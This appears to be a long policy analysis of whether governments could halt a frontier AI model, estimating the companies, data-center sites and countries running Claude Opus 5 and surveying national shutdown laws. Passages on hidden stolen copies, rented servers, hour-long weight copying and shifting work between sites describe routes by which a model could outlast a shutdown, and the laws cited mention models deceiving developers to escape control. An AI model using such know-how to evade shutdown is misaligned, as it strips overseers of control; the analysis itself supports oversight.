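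On January 30 the Garante ordered both companies to stop processing Italian users' data. The order took effect immediately, according to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns* reports that the authority also asked the Italian government to block the app.

The order covered two named companies and one chatbot service, but not the model's weights, which other people could already download and run. An Italian company could have run DeepSeek's model on a server in Milan, or used a copy at an American host, without sending anything to the two Chinese companies. Blocking the app completely would not have stopped either copy.

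This was consistent with the Garante's aim of protecting Italians' personal data, since a copy in Milan that sends nothing to China avoids much of that problem. A regulator worried about what the model itself could do would have needed a very different order, addressed to every host and private user it could find, most of them outside Italy.

Attackers breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, writes that the attackers used a Chinese-made security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If they ran a downloaded copy of the model, DeepSeek could not have shut it off, and a government could not have stopped it by blocking DeepSeek's app.

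### How long replacement would take

News coverage of the House report has made removal sound slower than the chairmen's foreword does. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports a warning that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen use those figures to describe earlier cases, mainly network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace. For AI models, they write that replacing the adapted versions "can take months of work" and that tracing them is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

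A timetable of months is believable. A company such as Airbnb has trained its version on its own material and connected it to its own systems, so it must prepare and test a substitute before switching. The Pentagon gave itself about six months to stop using Claude. But customers who lost Fable 5 after three days could presumably go back to the model they had used before. The timetable probably depends more on how long people have relied on a model than on how many machines run it.

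However, a company that has replaced a model may still have the old weights, so the report's estimate of months covers only moving known users to something else. Removing every copy has no comparable timetable, since nobody would know when the work was finished.

The chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They also recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The lists would make it much easier to find copies at companies that obey the rules, but would do little to help find copies held by a criminal group or a foreign army.

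### A lead of a few months

Copies outside anyone's control matter more if they are nearly as capable as the best closed models. Mahmood, a witness before the House select committee on China in April 2026, estimated that China's most advanced AI was about seven months behind America's. The two chairmen argue that it is no longer safe to assume even a six-month gap, particularly in cybersecurity. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had been judged too dangerous for general release.

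That example supports a shorter lag in cybersecurity, but the lag was still about five months, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in the meantime. The lag has been even shorter on some tasks. For example, Kimi K3's published score on command-line work was slightly above Fable 5's only weeks after Fable 5's release, though one test is weak evidence of a model's overall ability.

The lag limits what a government gains by withdrawing a closed model. Fable 5 appeared in June 2026. If open-weight models take five to seven months to catch up, one of similar ability should arrive between November 2026 and January 2027. After that, a new order against Fable 5 could still take it offline within hours, but anyone who wanted similar abilities for an attack could download the open-weight model.

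## Counting the sites and companies behind one model

The sites and companies behind a closed model are easier to count than those behind Kimi K3. Only the developer, its hosts and a few special customers should have its weights, and the companies publish a fair amount about where it runs.

Claude Opus 5 is a good test case because Amazon publishes a detailed list of its regions. Anthropic released the model on July 24, 2026, and two months later released a stronger one, described in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). But Amazon still listed Opus 5 as active in early November and had promised to offer it until at least July 2027. The region figures below date from early November 2026, and the site figures from June to late November. Both sets of figures exclude any copies on classified military networks.

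### Three operators and at least five chip owners

Customers can get Opus 5 directly from Anthropic, through Google Cloud, through Microsoft Foundry, or through the two Amazon services that AWS (2026) lists, Bedrock and the Claude Platform on AWS. Only three companies run the model behind these five services: Anthropic, Amazon and probably Google.

More companies own the chips. They include Amazon and Google, which Epoch AI lists as Anthropic's main suppliers, as well as Microsoft and SpaceX. A fifth owner, AI XPV Platform, is much less well known. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner*, it owns Google TPUs that probably serve Anthropic at Lake Mariner, a former coal plant on the New York shore of Lake Ontario, and Fluidstack leases the buildings. There may be others like it, since Microsoft rents some of its AI chips from smaller companies.

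### From 35 regions to about 20

Amazon's customers can send requests for Opus 5 to 35 regions in 26 countries and territories, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 5*. This is a poor count of the places that have a copy, because the list still includes the Bahrain region, which was not operational two months earlier.

The same page names about 20 regions where Amazon may process the requests. Eighteen are destinations in the geographic profiles for North America, Europe, India and Australia. The other two are Seoul and one of Amazon's two regions for US government customers, where Amazon offers to process a request in the region that receives it.

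| Area | Regions that accept requests | Regions named as processing them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States and Canada | 8 | 7 |
| Europe | 8 | 8 |
| India | 2 | 2 |
| Australia | 2 | 2 |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | 9 | 1 |
| Middle East, Africa, Latin America | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 20 |

These 20 regions are in 13 countries. The list shows where Amazon may send a request, but it doesn't prove that each region has a copy of the model. For example, Amazon may process a request that arrives in Calgary either there or in one of three American regions, and it could be sending all such requests to the American ones.

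A stricter count includes only the copies of Opus 5 that Amazon needs to keep its promises about where it processes requests. Amazon offers to keep requests inside any one of six regions: Seoul, Northern Virginia, the government region, Stockholm, Ireland and Melbourne. The Indian profile contains only Mumbai and Hyderabad, so at least one of those must have a copy too. Amazon must therefore be running Opus 5 in at least seven regions across six countries.

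The upper limit depends on 14 regions, including Tokyo, Singapore and São Paulo, that customers can use only with global routing. In its general documentation, AWS says the destinations for that routing include all commercial regions, but in the announcement for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Dickens limits them to regions "where the model is deployed". The narrower version is more believable, because a region without the weights can't answer requests. An Amazon article about older Claude models, reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, also tells customers in Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Indonesia that another region may process their requests. Some of the 14 probably just pass requests along, but it isn't known how many.

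Google and Microsoft add fewer known regions. Anthropic says Google Cloud can keep Claude's processing within any of three areas, so Google needs a copy of the model in at least three regions. Google's true number is probably higher. Anthropic advertises regional guarantees in Japan and Singapore, and Amazon offers none there for Opus 5, so either Google provides them or they apply to other models. Microsoft can keep processing within a chosen area only in the United States, so it needs at least one region with a copy.

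### Finding the sites from above

A region is an administrative unit, so anyone trying to cut the power would need to know which buildings are involved. Epoch AI's directory is the best public source on these buildings. In late November it covered 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers themselves. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts.

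Epoch AI's researchers look for the sites in satellite images. According to Epoch's *Methodology*, an AI data center needs a lot of cooling equipment, rows of diesel generators for backup, and usually a substation. The researchers estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment and permits, then work out how many chips that power could run. They express the result in *H100-equivalents*, the computing power of one NVIDIA H100, an older AI chip.

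Four of these sites are known or likely to serve Anthropic:

| Site | Date of estimate | H100-equivalents | IT power | Chip owner | Users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Late November | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | SpaceX | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceX |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | October 19 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | June 16 | 276,000 | 340 MW | SpaceX | Anthropic |
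| Lake Mariner, New York | August 24 | 59,000 | 42 MW | AI XPV Platform | Probably Anthropic |

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2* identify the users of the two Memphis sites. None of the entries lists the models that run at a site, so some sites may not run Opus 5. Some of the chips are probably training new models.

Epoch counts buildings as one site if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and share a hardware owner or an operator. New Carlisle counts as one site but has 18 buildings in operation, and someone trying to shut it down from outside might have to deal with each of them. Two sites can also share an address. Epoch lists the chips that a company called Core42 owns at Lake Mariner separately, but cutting off the whole property would stop both companies' machines.

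The estimates are uncertain even for large sites. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts the two newest buildings there as operational based on how long ago their roofs were finished, without direct evidence that the chips are running. At Core42's part of Lake Mariner, Epoch counted the second building as operational from March 31. But drone video from May 8 showed no movement in the cooling fans, according to notes in a copy of Epoch's data published by the visualization group Globaia (2026).

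The figures also go out of date quickly. New Carlisle grew from 300,000 to 818,000 H100-equivalents in a year, and Colossus 2 grew by about a third between August and late November.

### What the site record leaves out

Those four sites leave out some of Anthropic's biggest suppliers. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Claude was running on a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, spread across Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi. Most of those chips did inference. About half a million were in Indiana, so roughly as many were in the other two states. By Epoch's conversion, the chips outside Indiana add another 300,000 H100-equivalents at two or more sites.

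The gap is larger for Google. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s $50B AI Bet Starts in Texas and New York* reports that Anthropic's 2025 agreement with Google covered up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity, but apart from Lake Mariner, it isn't known which buildings the TPUs went to. If Google supplied the full million and all were the newest type in Epoch's data, they would have the computing power of about 2.3 million H100s, nearly three times that of New Carlisle.

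The Microsoft sites that run Claude are also unknown. The directory includes two Microsoft data centers in San Antonio, each with an estimated 12,750 chips of the generation that Claude uses on Azure. It lists no user for either, so Claude might run at one, both or neither.

Amazon runs Claude for its own customers through Bedrock, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether those chips should count as Anthropic's. An estimate of Anthropic's computing might therefore leave out the copies of Claude in Sydney or Mumbai.

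In September the directory covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It covers huge campuses best, because a single rack in an ordinary data center doesn't need its own substation and can't be distinguished from above.

### The layered count

Amazon doesn't publish how many of a region's availability zones hold Opus 5, so the number of sites has to be inferred partly from the number of regions. Each region that must have a copy has at least one site, so there are at least 11: seven for Amazon, three for Google and one for Microsoft.

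A more realistic estimate includes Amazon's 20 named regions, the same minimum of three regions for Google and one for Microsoft, and six big campuses (the four in the table and one each in Pennsylvania and Mississippi). With one site per region, the total is 20 + 3 + 1 + 6 = 30. With three, it is 60 + 9 + 3 + 6 = 78. Counting all 35 of Amazon's regions at three sites each would bring the total to 123, and more Google regions would raise it further.

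| Layer | Firm minimum | Best estimate | Possible maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Companies operating inference | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Chip owners | 4 | 5 | Unknown |
| Amazon regions processing requests | 7 | 20 | 35 |
| Sites | 11 | 30 to 80 | Over 120 |
| Countries | 6 | About 13 | 26 or more |

The site estimate could be off by a factor of two, and its least certain part is the number of zones. Amazon could settle that number quickly, since it must know where it has loaded the model, and Google knows the same about its own regions. Governments that wanted a reliable count would do better to require one from the operators than to commission more satellite pictures.

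### How few sites hold most of the capacity

"How many sites must stop?" has two very different answers, depending on whether the aim is to shrink the service or to end it. To shrink it, someone would start with the largest site and work down. If the sites have capacities *c₁*, *c₂* and so on, from largest to smallest, and the total is *C*, then the number needed to remove a share *f* is the smallest *k* for which

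c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k ≥ f × C

AI computing overall is quite concentrated. The five largest sites in the directory account for 4.4 of the 15.7 gigawatts listed, or 28 percent. Removing half of the listed power would mean shutting down between 11 and 34 of the 99 sites.

Anthropic's recorded capacity is more concentrated than that. The main uncertainty is how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic uses. The June agreement covered about 325,000 chips at the two Memphis sites, of which at least 220,000 were at Colossus 1. The remaining 105,000 or so, at Colossus 2, would be equivalent to about 265,000 H100s. Anthropic's monthly payments to SpaceX have since risen about two and a half times, so its share of Colossus 2 has probably grown. That share can't exceed the capacity of the whole site, which is equivalent to 1,475,000 H100s.

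New Carlisle alone has 58 percent of Anthropic's recorded capacity if we use the low figure for Colossus 2, while Colossus 2 alone has 56 percent if we use the high figure. For some figures in between, it takes both sites to reach half. In every case, removing 90 percent of the capacity would require shutting down three sites, New Carlisle and the two in Memphis.

But the record is incomplete, and the missing capacity makes a big difference. Suppose the four sites hold 44 percent of what Anthropic uses, the directory's coverage for the world as a whole. Suppose also that the missing sites are as large as the directory's average, which was about 162,000 H100-equivalents in September. The results are then:

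| | Recorded sites only | With missing capacity added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sites in total | 4 | 15 to 25 |
| Sites to stop for half | 1 or 2 | 5 or 6 |
| Sites to stop for 90 percent | 3 | 13 to 21 |

The 44 percent is an assumption, but it fits the other evidence. It implies that between 1.8 and 3.3 million H100-equivalents are missing, and the unlocated Trainium chips and the full Google order would come to about 2.6 million. The average site size is less certain. Google may have put its TPUs in a few very large sites, which would lower these numbers. Copies on Bedrock may be spread over many small sites, which would raise the number for 90 percent.

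All of this concerns Anthropic's computing as a whole, which Opus 5 shares with newer models and with training. Anthropic can move chips between these uses. Still, stopping five or six of these sites would probably cause a shortage of Claude within minutes.

### Why the last copy takes so many more

If Anthropic lost 90 percent of its capacity, it would still have 320,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents. A copy of Kimi K3 fits on eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips, which equal about 20 H100s. Opus 5's size is not public, but if a copy needs about the same amount of hardware, the remaining capacity could run 16,000 to 30,000 copies.

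Stopping every copy of the model requires stopping every site that has one, whatever its size. New Carlisle has about 14 times the computing power of Lake Mariner, but each counts as one site, as does a building in Stockholm with a single server. All of the estimated 30 to 80 sites would have to stop, whereas stopping five or six would remove half the capacity.

Capacity is also spread unevenly across countries. All six known campuses are in the United States, so a shutdown there could remove most of the recorded capacity. Copies of the model would remain in about a dozen other countries, each with perhaps a small part of the total.

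Which measure matters depends on the danger. Removing 90 percent of the capacity would help a lot if millions of people were using a model to write malicious software, though those who kept access could still do harm. It might do nothing to stop one copy working by itself on something dangerous, because a single copy needs only about 0.0006 percent of the lower estimate of Anthropic's total computing capacity.

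### Four situations

The number of parties to reach depends mostly on who agrees to help.

| Situation | Who has to act | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer cooperates | Anthropic, Amazon and probably Google | 3 companies |
| The developer refuses, but the hosts cooperate | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, AI XPV Platform | At least 5 companies |
| Both refuse | Whoever can cut off each site | Probably 30 to 80 sites in about 13 countries |
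| Someone has copied the weights to unknown places | Unknown | No count |

If Anthropic cooperates, Microsoft and SpaceX don't have to do anything. If Amazon and Google also do what Anthropic asks, the government would need to contact only Anthropic, as it did in June. If there were a copy on a classified network, the Pentagon would also have to be involved.

If Anthropic refuses to shut the model down, the owners of the machines have to switch them off. Anthropic is the only listed user at New Carlisle and Colossus 1, so Amazon and SpaceX could switch off those entire sites without harming another customer, unlike at Colossus 2.

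One host's refusal could undermine a shutdown, but how much again depends on the measure. If only SpaceX refused, Anthropic would keep between 38 and 67 percent of its recorded capacity. If only AI XPV Platform refused, Anthropic would keep at most 4 percent. That would be far too little to serve Claude's customers, but Lake Mariner could hold nearly 3,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. Anthropic would still have the weights and could look for a sixth host.

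If the hosts also refuse, someone has to cut off each site from outside, so each additional site adds work. Disconnecting a site from the electric grid would not be enough, because large data centers have backup generators. At Colossus 2, SpaceX's AI company installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, so stopping that one site could involve authorities in two states. Some hosts might also move work to sites that are still running while the first ones are being cut off.

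These totals are for one model. Shutting down all frontier models would also involve OpenAI's hosts, Google's own sites for Gemini and many others, though the lists overlap. Amazon and Google, for example, would be on nearly all of them.

### Where else a copy could run

The sites that could hold Opus 5 far outnumber those that do. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI companies. Much of it belongs to other businesses, research groups and governments, or is used for other work inside the big technology companies.

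Southgate Melbourne, a small site in the directory owned by the Australian company Firmus, has about 18,400 B300 chips, according to Globaia. At eight chips per copy, it could hold 2,300 copies of Kimi K3. The directory's sites had a total of 13.9 million H100-equivalents in early September, according to the same data. If that was 44 percent of the world's supply, about 17.7 million more were outside the directory, enough for hundreds of thousands of copies.

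A site with suitable chips counts only once someone has copied the model's weights there, which takes time, permission and unused chips.

Time is the smallest of these obstacles, since copying and loading the weights may take only about an hour. Getting permission is harder, because Anthropic limits who can copy the weights, and a host that loaded them without its agreement would be stealing them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so their cooperation in a shutdown would close off most of the large places a copy could go.

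Idle chips are also scarce, so a new host would have to stop other work or break a promise to a paying customer. This shortage matters a lot to someone who wants to restore Claude for millions of users, but hardly at all to someone who wants one copy. The software must also suit the chips. Anthropic already runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA's chips, so it could use most of the world's supply, but a thief who took only the weights would have to recreate some of that software.

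### Why hidden copies have no count

Once the weights have gone to unknown places, the directory and the region lists no longer help, because they cover sites that their owners advertise or can't hide. Someone with a stolen copy needs one or two servers, could rent them under another name, and has no reason to advertise them.

Inspectors could search, but a search gives a total only if they know how good it was. If they have a chance *d* of finding any one hidden copy, then

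estimated number of copies = copies found / d

If inspectors find three hidden copies, there were probably about six if *d*, the chance of finding any given hidden copy, is 50 percent, and about 60 if it is 5 percent. To measure *d*, the inspectors would need a sample of hidden copies whose locations they already knew, but any sample they could collect would be missing the best-hidden copies. If they find none, the formula gives an estimate of zero whatever *d* is, and that estimate is worthless when *d* is small.

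The number of copies can also change during the search, because a holder who learns that inspectors are coming can make another in less than an hour.

Investigators can count the copies again only if the copying left a record. If Anthropic's logs recorded someone sending the weights to exactly four addresses, investigators could start with those four places and check each one's records for further copies. This would work only if the logs were complete and the thief had not also carried a copy out of the building on a drive.

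### Testing the two answers

Some people expect a shutdown to be fairly easy because AI needs large data centers, and the capacity figures largely support them. Researchers found the biggest sites using public satellite images and permits, and a few campuses hold most of Anthropic's recorded computing capacity. Nobody could secretly run a service for Claude's millions of users. As far as is publicly known, Opus 5 also meets Barnett and colleagues' condition that the system is still inside data centers.

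A gigawatt campus in Indiana is easy to find, but the last copy of a model could be on one server in a rented room, which would be much harder to locate. If the operators wouldn't provide a list of sites, the authorities would probably miss some.

Opus 5 runs in many places and has no single switch, but shutting it down is easier than that suggests when the companies cooperate. Amazon can stop the model in 35 regions with much the same decision as in seven, so adding regions adds no new company to persuade. The dozens of sites become a serious obstacle only after both Anthropic and its hosts have refused, and that refusal would be a bigger problem for a government than the number of sites. Sienicki and Sienicki's warning about spare copies applies best when the companies refuse.

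The lack of any count for copies in unknown places is consistent with Vermeer's pessimism about stopping a rogue AI.

The gap between how many sites must close to shrink the service and how many must close to end it will probably widen. The record for power at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. New Carlisle is due to reach 1.7 million H100-equivalents in early 2028. River Bend in Louisiana, one of the sites planned for Anthropic, is due to open its first hall in the second quarter of 2027, with 245 megawatts in its initial phase and room for five times as much, according to notes by the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood. Campuses like these concentrate capacity in fewer places. But residency rules can add small sites in other countries, which hardly change total capacity but would also have to close for a complete halt.

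## Which governments could order a stop

Claude Opus 5 runs in about 13 countries, and each of their governments could try to order the machines on its territory shut down. The United States could also apply its laws to many of the machines abroad, because Anthropic, Amazon and Google are American companies. But few governments have a law written for this purpose, and most existing laws are slow to use or cover something narrower than the running copies.

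### Three grounds for an order

A government needs a legal basis to give orders about a machine. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a review of data centers outside the United States, explains the two principles that matter most here. The *territorial principle* gives a state authority over what happens inside its borders. The *nationality principle* gives it authority over its own citizens and companies, even when they act abroad. A running copy of a model usually involves both a developer and a host, so a government can have up to three grounds for an order: the developer is based in its country, the host is based there, or the machines are located there.

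The three can point to different countries. Suppose an American cloud company runs Kimi K3 in a building in Sweden:

| Ground | Kimi K3 on an American cloud in Sweden | Claude Opus 5 on Bedrock in Stockholm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's country | China | United States |
| Host's country | United States | United States |
| Country where the machines stand | Sweden | Sweden |

China could order Moonshot to close its own Kimi service, but Moonshot has no way to stop the copy in Sweden. The American host could end the program remotely, and Swedish officials could go to the building and have the power cut. A government's power to stop a model therefore depends on which companies and buildings are under its legal authority. Authority over the developer is much more useful for Opus 5, because Amazon would probably block the model if Anthropic asked.

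The territorial principle also covers conduct abroad that has substantial effects inside a country, so a government can claim authority even if only the users are there. Italy's order against DeepSeek is an example.

Two governments with valid claims can also give opposite orders. Richardson and colleagues point out that a claim does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. If the United States ordered Amazon to stop the Stockholm copy and Sweden ordered it to keep the copy running, Amazon would have to break one country's law.

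### Laws that let an authority stop an AI system

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or be able to stop it. Three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system while it is running. The other four apply to a service or to someone's use of a system.

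| Place | Who may order the stop | What stops | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, general-purpose models | European Commission | The model's availability on the EU market | No fixed deadline |
| EU, high-risk systems | National authorities | The system's availability | The company gets up to 15 working days to act first |
| South Korea | Head of any central government agency | An AI technology or service | No fixed deadline; for imminent harm to people |
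| China | Several regulators | The service | After the company refuses to correct a problem, or in serious cases |
| Vietnam | Responsible state agency | The AI system | "When necessary" after a serious incident |

All of these are enacted laws or regulations, though the EU's AI Act applies in stages. The Act requires a "stop" button only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and only someone working for the organization using the system may press it, so no public authority can. A separate rule covers models like Opus 5 and lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall them. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

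The Commission's power concerns the European market, so it may not cover every copy in Europe. If Anthropic withdrew Opus 5 from European customers, Amazon might still be allowed to use its Stockholm machines to answer requests from Brazil.

South Korea's rule looks the fastest. Since 2020, the head of any central agency has been able to ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life or health, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the law gives the power to every agency and sets up no organization to use it. A newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to carry out such a shutdown, which suggests that the practical details are still unfinished. It also lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only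 after an investigation.

China's rules mainly control information. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it. Since July 2026, providers of chatbots that imitate people must also limit or stop their service if they find a major security threat. Regulators normally begin with warnings and orders to correct the problem. The largest fine under the July 2026 rules is 200,000 yuan, roughly $28,000. These powers could stop Moonshot's own service but are unlikely to stop a copy of Kimi K3 running on an American company's machines.

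Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete at dividing responsibilities. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system. The state can also require a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for them to act. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, the state can request a shutdown before anything has gone wrong if it finds a risk of serious harm.

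### What the stop laws leave out

According to Perez, none of the laws in force covers the servers, chips or power supply that a system runs on. Those belong mostly to hosts and electricity companies, so these laws would be little help to a government if Anthropic refused to withdraw Opus 5.

None of the forty provides for stopping a system at several points at once. In the EU, a company that suspends a system must notify others, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. This is a serious omission for a model that can move between regions.

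Perez's survey leaves out general laws, which can be more powerful than the laws it covers. The American government took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline with an export-control letter. In the UAE, the fire department cut the power to a burning Amazon data center. Most governments probably have emergency or police powers that would let them close a building, so the survey is better evidence of how little they have prepared for an AI shutdown than of what they could do under pressure.

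Perez also tried to measure how much the missing law matters by having two AI models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, about 80 percent. In 632 of those cases, a stop was conceivable but lacked something necessary, which was legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126.

The result was reversed for systems that act with little supervision, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so these cases are a poor guide to data centers, where the means of switching off a machine already exist. The overall figure also depends on Perez's debatable choice to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The study supports the view that authority is often missing, but it can't show how often it would be missing for a frontier model.

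### American law, bills and promises

The United States has no law written for stopping a running frontier model, although most of the leading developers are there. The measures Perez reviews have very different legal force:

| Measure | Status | Power to stop a running model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14,409 | Issued June 2026 | None |
| California's SB 53 | Law | None; developers must report serious incidents |
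| New York's RAISE Act | Law; current version takes effect January 2027 | None; developers must report serious incidents |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Law, operative since August 2026 | Can end one licensee's use of a system |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, introduced in Congress July 2026 | Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, September 2026 | None |

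Under reporting laws in California and New York, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to escape its controls, if the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Neither law lets the official who receives the report stop the model.

California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the licensed AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. Other customers keep their access to the system.

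The AI Kill Switch Act would go much further. It would require large developers to be able to stop inference, cut off access, block a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. After a defined type of incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The developer would then have to preserve the weights, so the bill provides for withdrawal and halt but rules out immediate removal. Like the laws already in force, it doesn't cover the servers, chips or power supply. If the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing the bill, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

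In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stronger rule, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model and all modified versions they controlled. The requirement would also have covered operators of computing clusters, including some hosts. Developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

The voluntary measures mostly concern models that developers have not yet released. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest and without a legal order. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise in their safety policies to delay or withhold a model in some circumstances, but Perez found no commitment in those policies to keep the ability to stop a running model. The September accord, which President Trump signed with executives of six companies and called "morally binding", recommends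 internal controls and outside audits but does not mention halting a system.

### Britain's proposed power over data centers

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers or the AI systems in them. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* lists supporters from several parties and shows that the House of Commons had not considered the amendment by June 3, 2026.

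The amendment fills several of the gaps that Perez found. Data center operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, keep a secure channel to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before they could restart. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days, and a court could cancel it or award compensation.

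But the conditions for using the power are strict. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had already helped to compromise a computer network, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The minister could not use the power against a model that merely looked dangerous. The power would also presumably cover only data centers in Britain, although a model running in Virginia could attack a British network just as well.

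Members of the House of Lords called for similar emergency powers in September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea within days. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

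That argument is good for models served from many countries, but weaker when the danger comes from machines in Britain. If a stolen copy were running in a data center near London, British officials would want a quick legal way to stop it, and an American order to the developer might not help.

The government has sought other powers through the same bill. In October it tabled a clause on cyber incidents involving AI, meant to help it find out how they happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the clause, Smith (2026) writes that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalize companies that refuse. The clause could cover a foreign developer if, for example, a British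 energy company relied on its model. These powers would let ministers examine a model, but they would need another way to stop one they found dangerous.

UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a separate proposal for the bill that comes closer to a power to order a stop. It would let the government direct important organizations to remove, disable or stop using a supplier's products if they threaten national security, even if the supplier is abroad. Such a direction could remove a model from British power stations, for example, while every copy of the model kept running.

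Ministers also worry about losing access to foreign models. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC in December that an AI law could cut Britain off from the newest ones (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). Smith cites research that provides some evidence for a milder version of this concern. It found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU.

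### The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

Some European governments and companies worry that the US government could switch off services they depend on. Amazon built the AWS European Sovereign Cloud partly for them and opened it in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. It is separate from Amazon's other regions, with its own logins, billing and network, and people who live in the EU operate it. A German company owned by Amazon runs the business. Amazon designed the cloud to keep working if it loses its connection to the rest of the world.

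The sovereign cloud has its own control plane, so blocking a model there would probably take a separate change by staff in Europe. When Amazon blocked Fable 5 "for all users in all regions" in June, it could act through the shared systems of its ordinary cloud.

It is unclear whether the sovereign cloud serves any frontier model. Its copy of the Bedrock manual uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an example, but the sample program sends its request to AWS's Northern Virginia region, and AWS warns in the manual that services may differ by region. Global routing would send requests to Amazon's commercial regions, outside the sovereign cloud, so it would hardly suit a customer that chose the sovereign cloud for its isolation. To serve a frontier model without those regions, the sovereign cloud would need the weights in Germany.

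Suppose Amazon's German subsidiary had a copy of Opus 5 and Washington wanted it stopped. Washington could order Anthropic to withdraw the model, and Anthropic could ask the subsidiary to block it. Washington could also order Amazon, as the owner, to instruct the subsidiary to block it. If the staff in Germany agreed, the result would be much the same as in June.

If a German court or the German government forbade the managers to comply with an order to stop, Amazon's American headquarters might have no technical way to stop the copy in Germany. Amazon could replace the managers or withhold software updates, but either would take time. The US government could also block exports of newer weights to Germany, but that would not affect the weights already there. Similarly, Anthropic cannot reach the Pentagon's copies of Claude once they are installed.

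This independence makes a shutdown ordered by the US government less certain, but it could make one ordered by Germany easier. The machines, the staff and the company that runs them would all be in Europe, so German authorities would not need help from anyone in Seattle.

### Which countries have the machines and which companies run them

Sovereign clouds are unusual. The United States hosts 54 percent of the world's computing capacity, according to a market estimate that Richardson and colleagues cite. To find out who operates the rest, they collected public information on 775 data center projects in 123 other countries, worth about $360 billion. They used the money invested in each project as a rough measure of its computing power.

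| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Companies from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these make up almost half of the total value because they tend to be the biggest. Excluding projects with no known operator, the American share of the value rises to about 75 percent. American companies are the only identified source of operator-linked investment in 26 countries, compared with eight for Chinese companies. The Chinese companies' projects are concentrated in Africa and South Asia.

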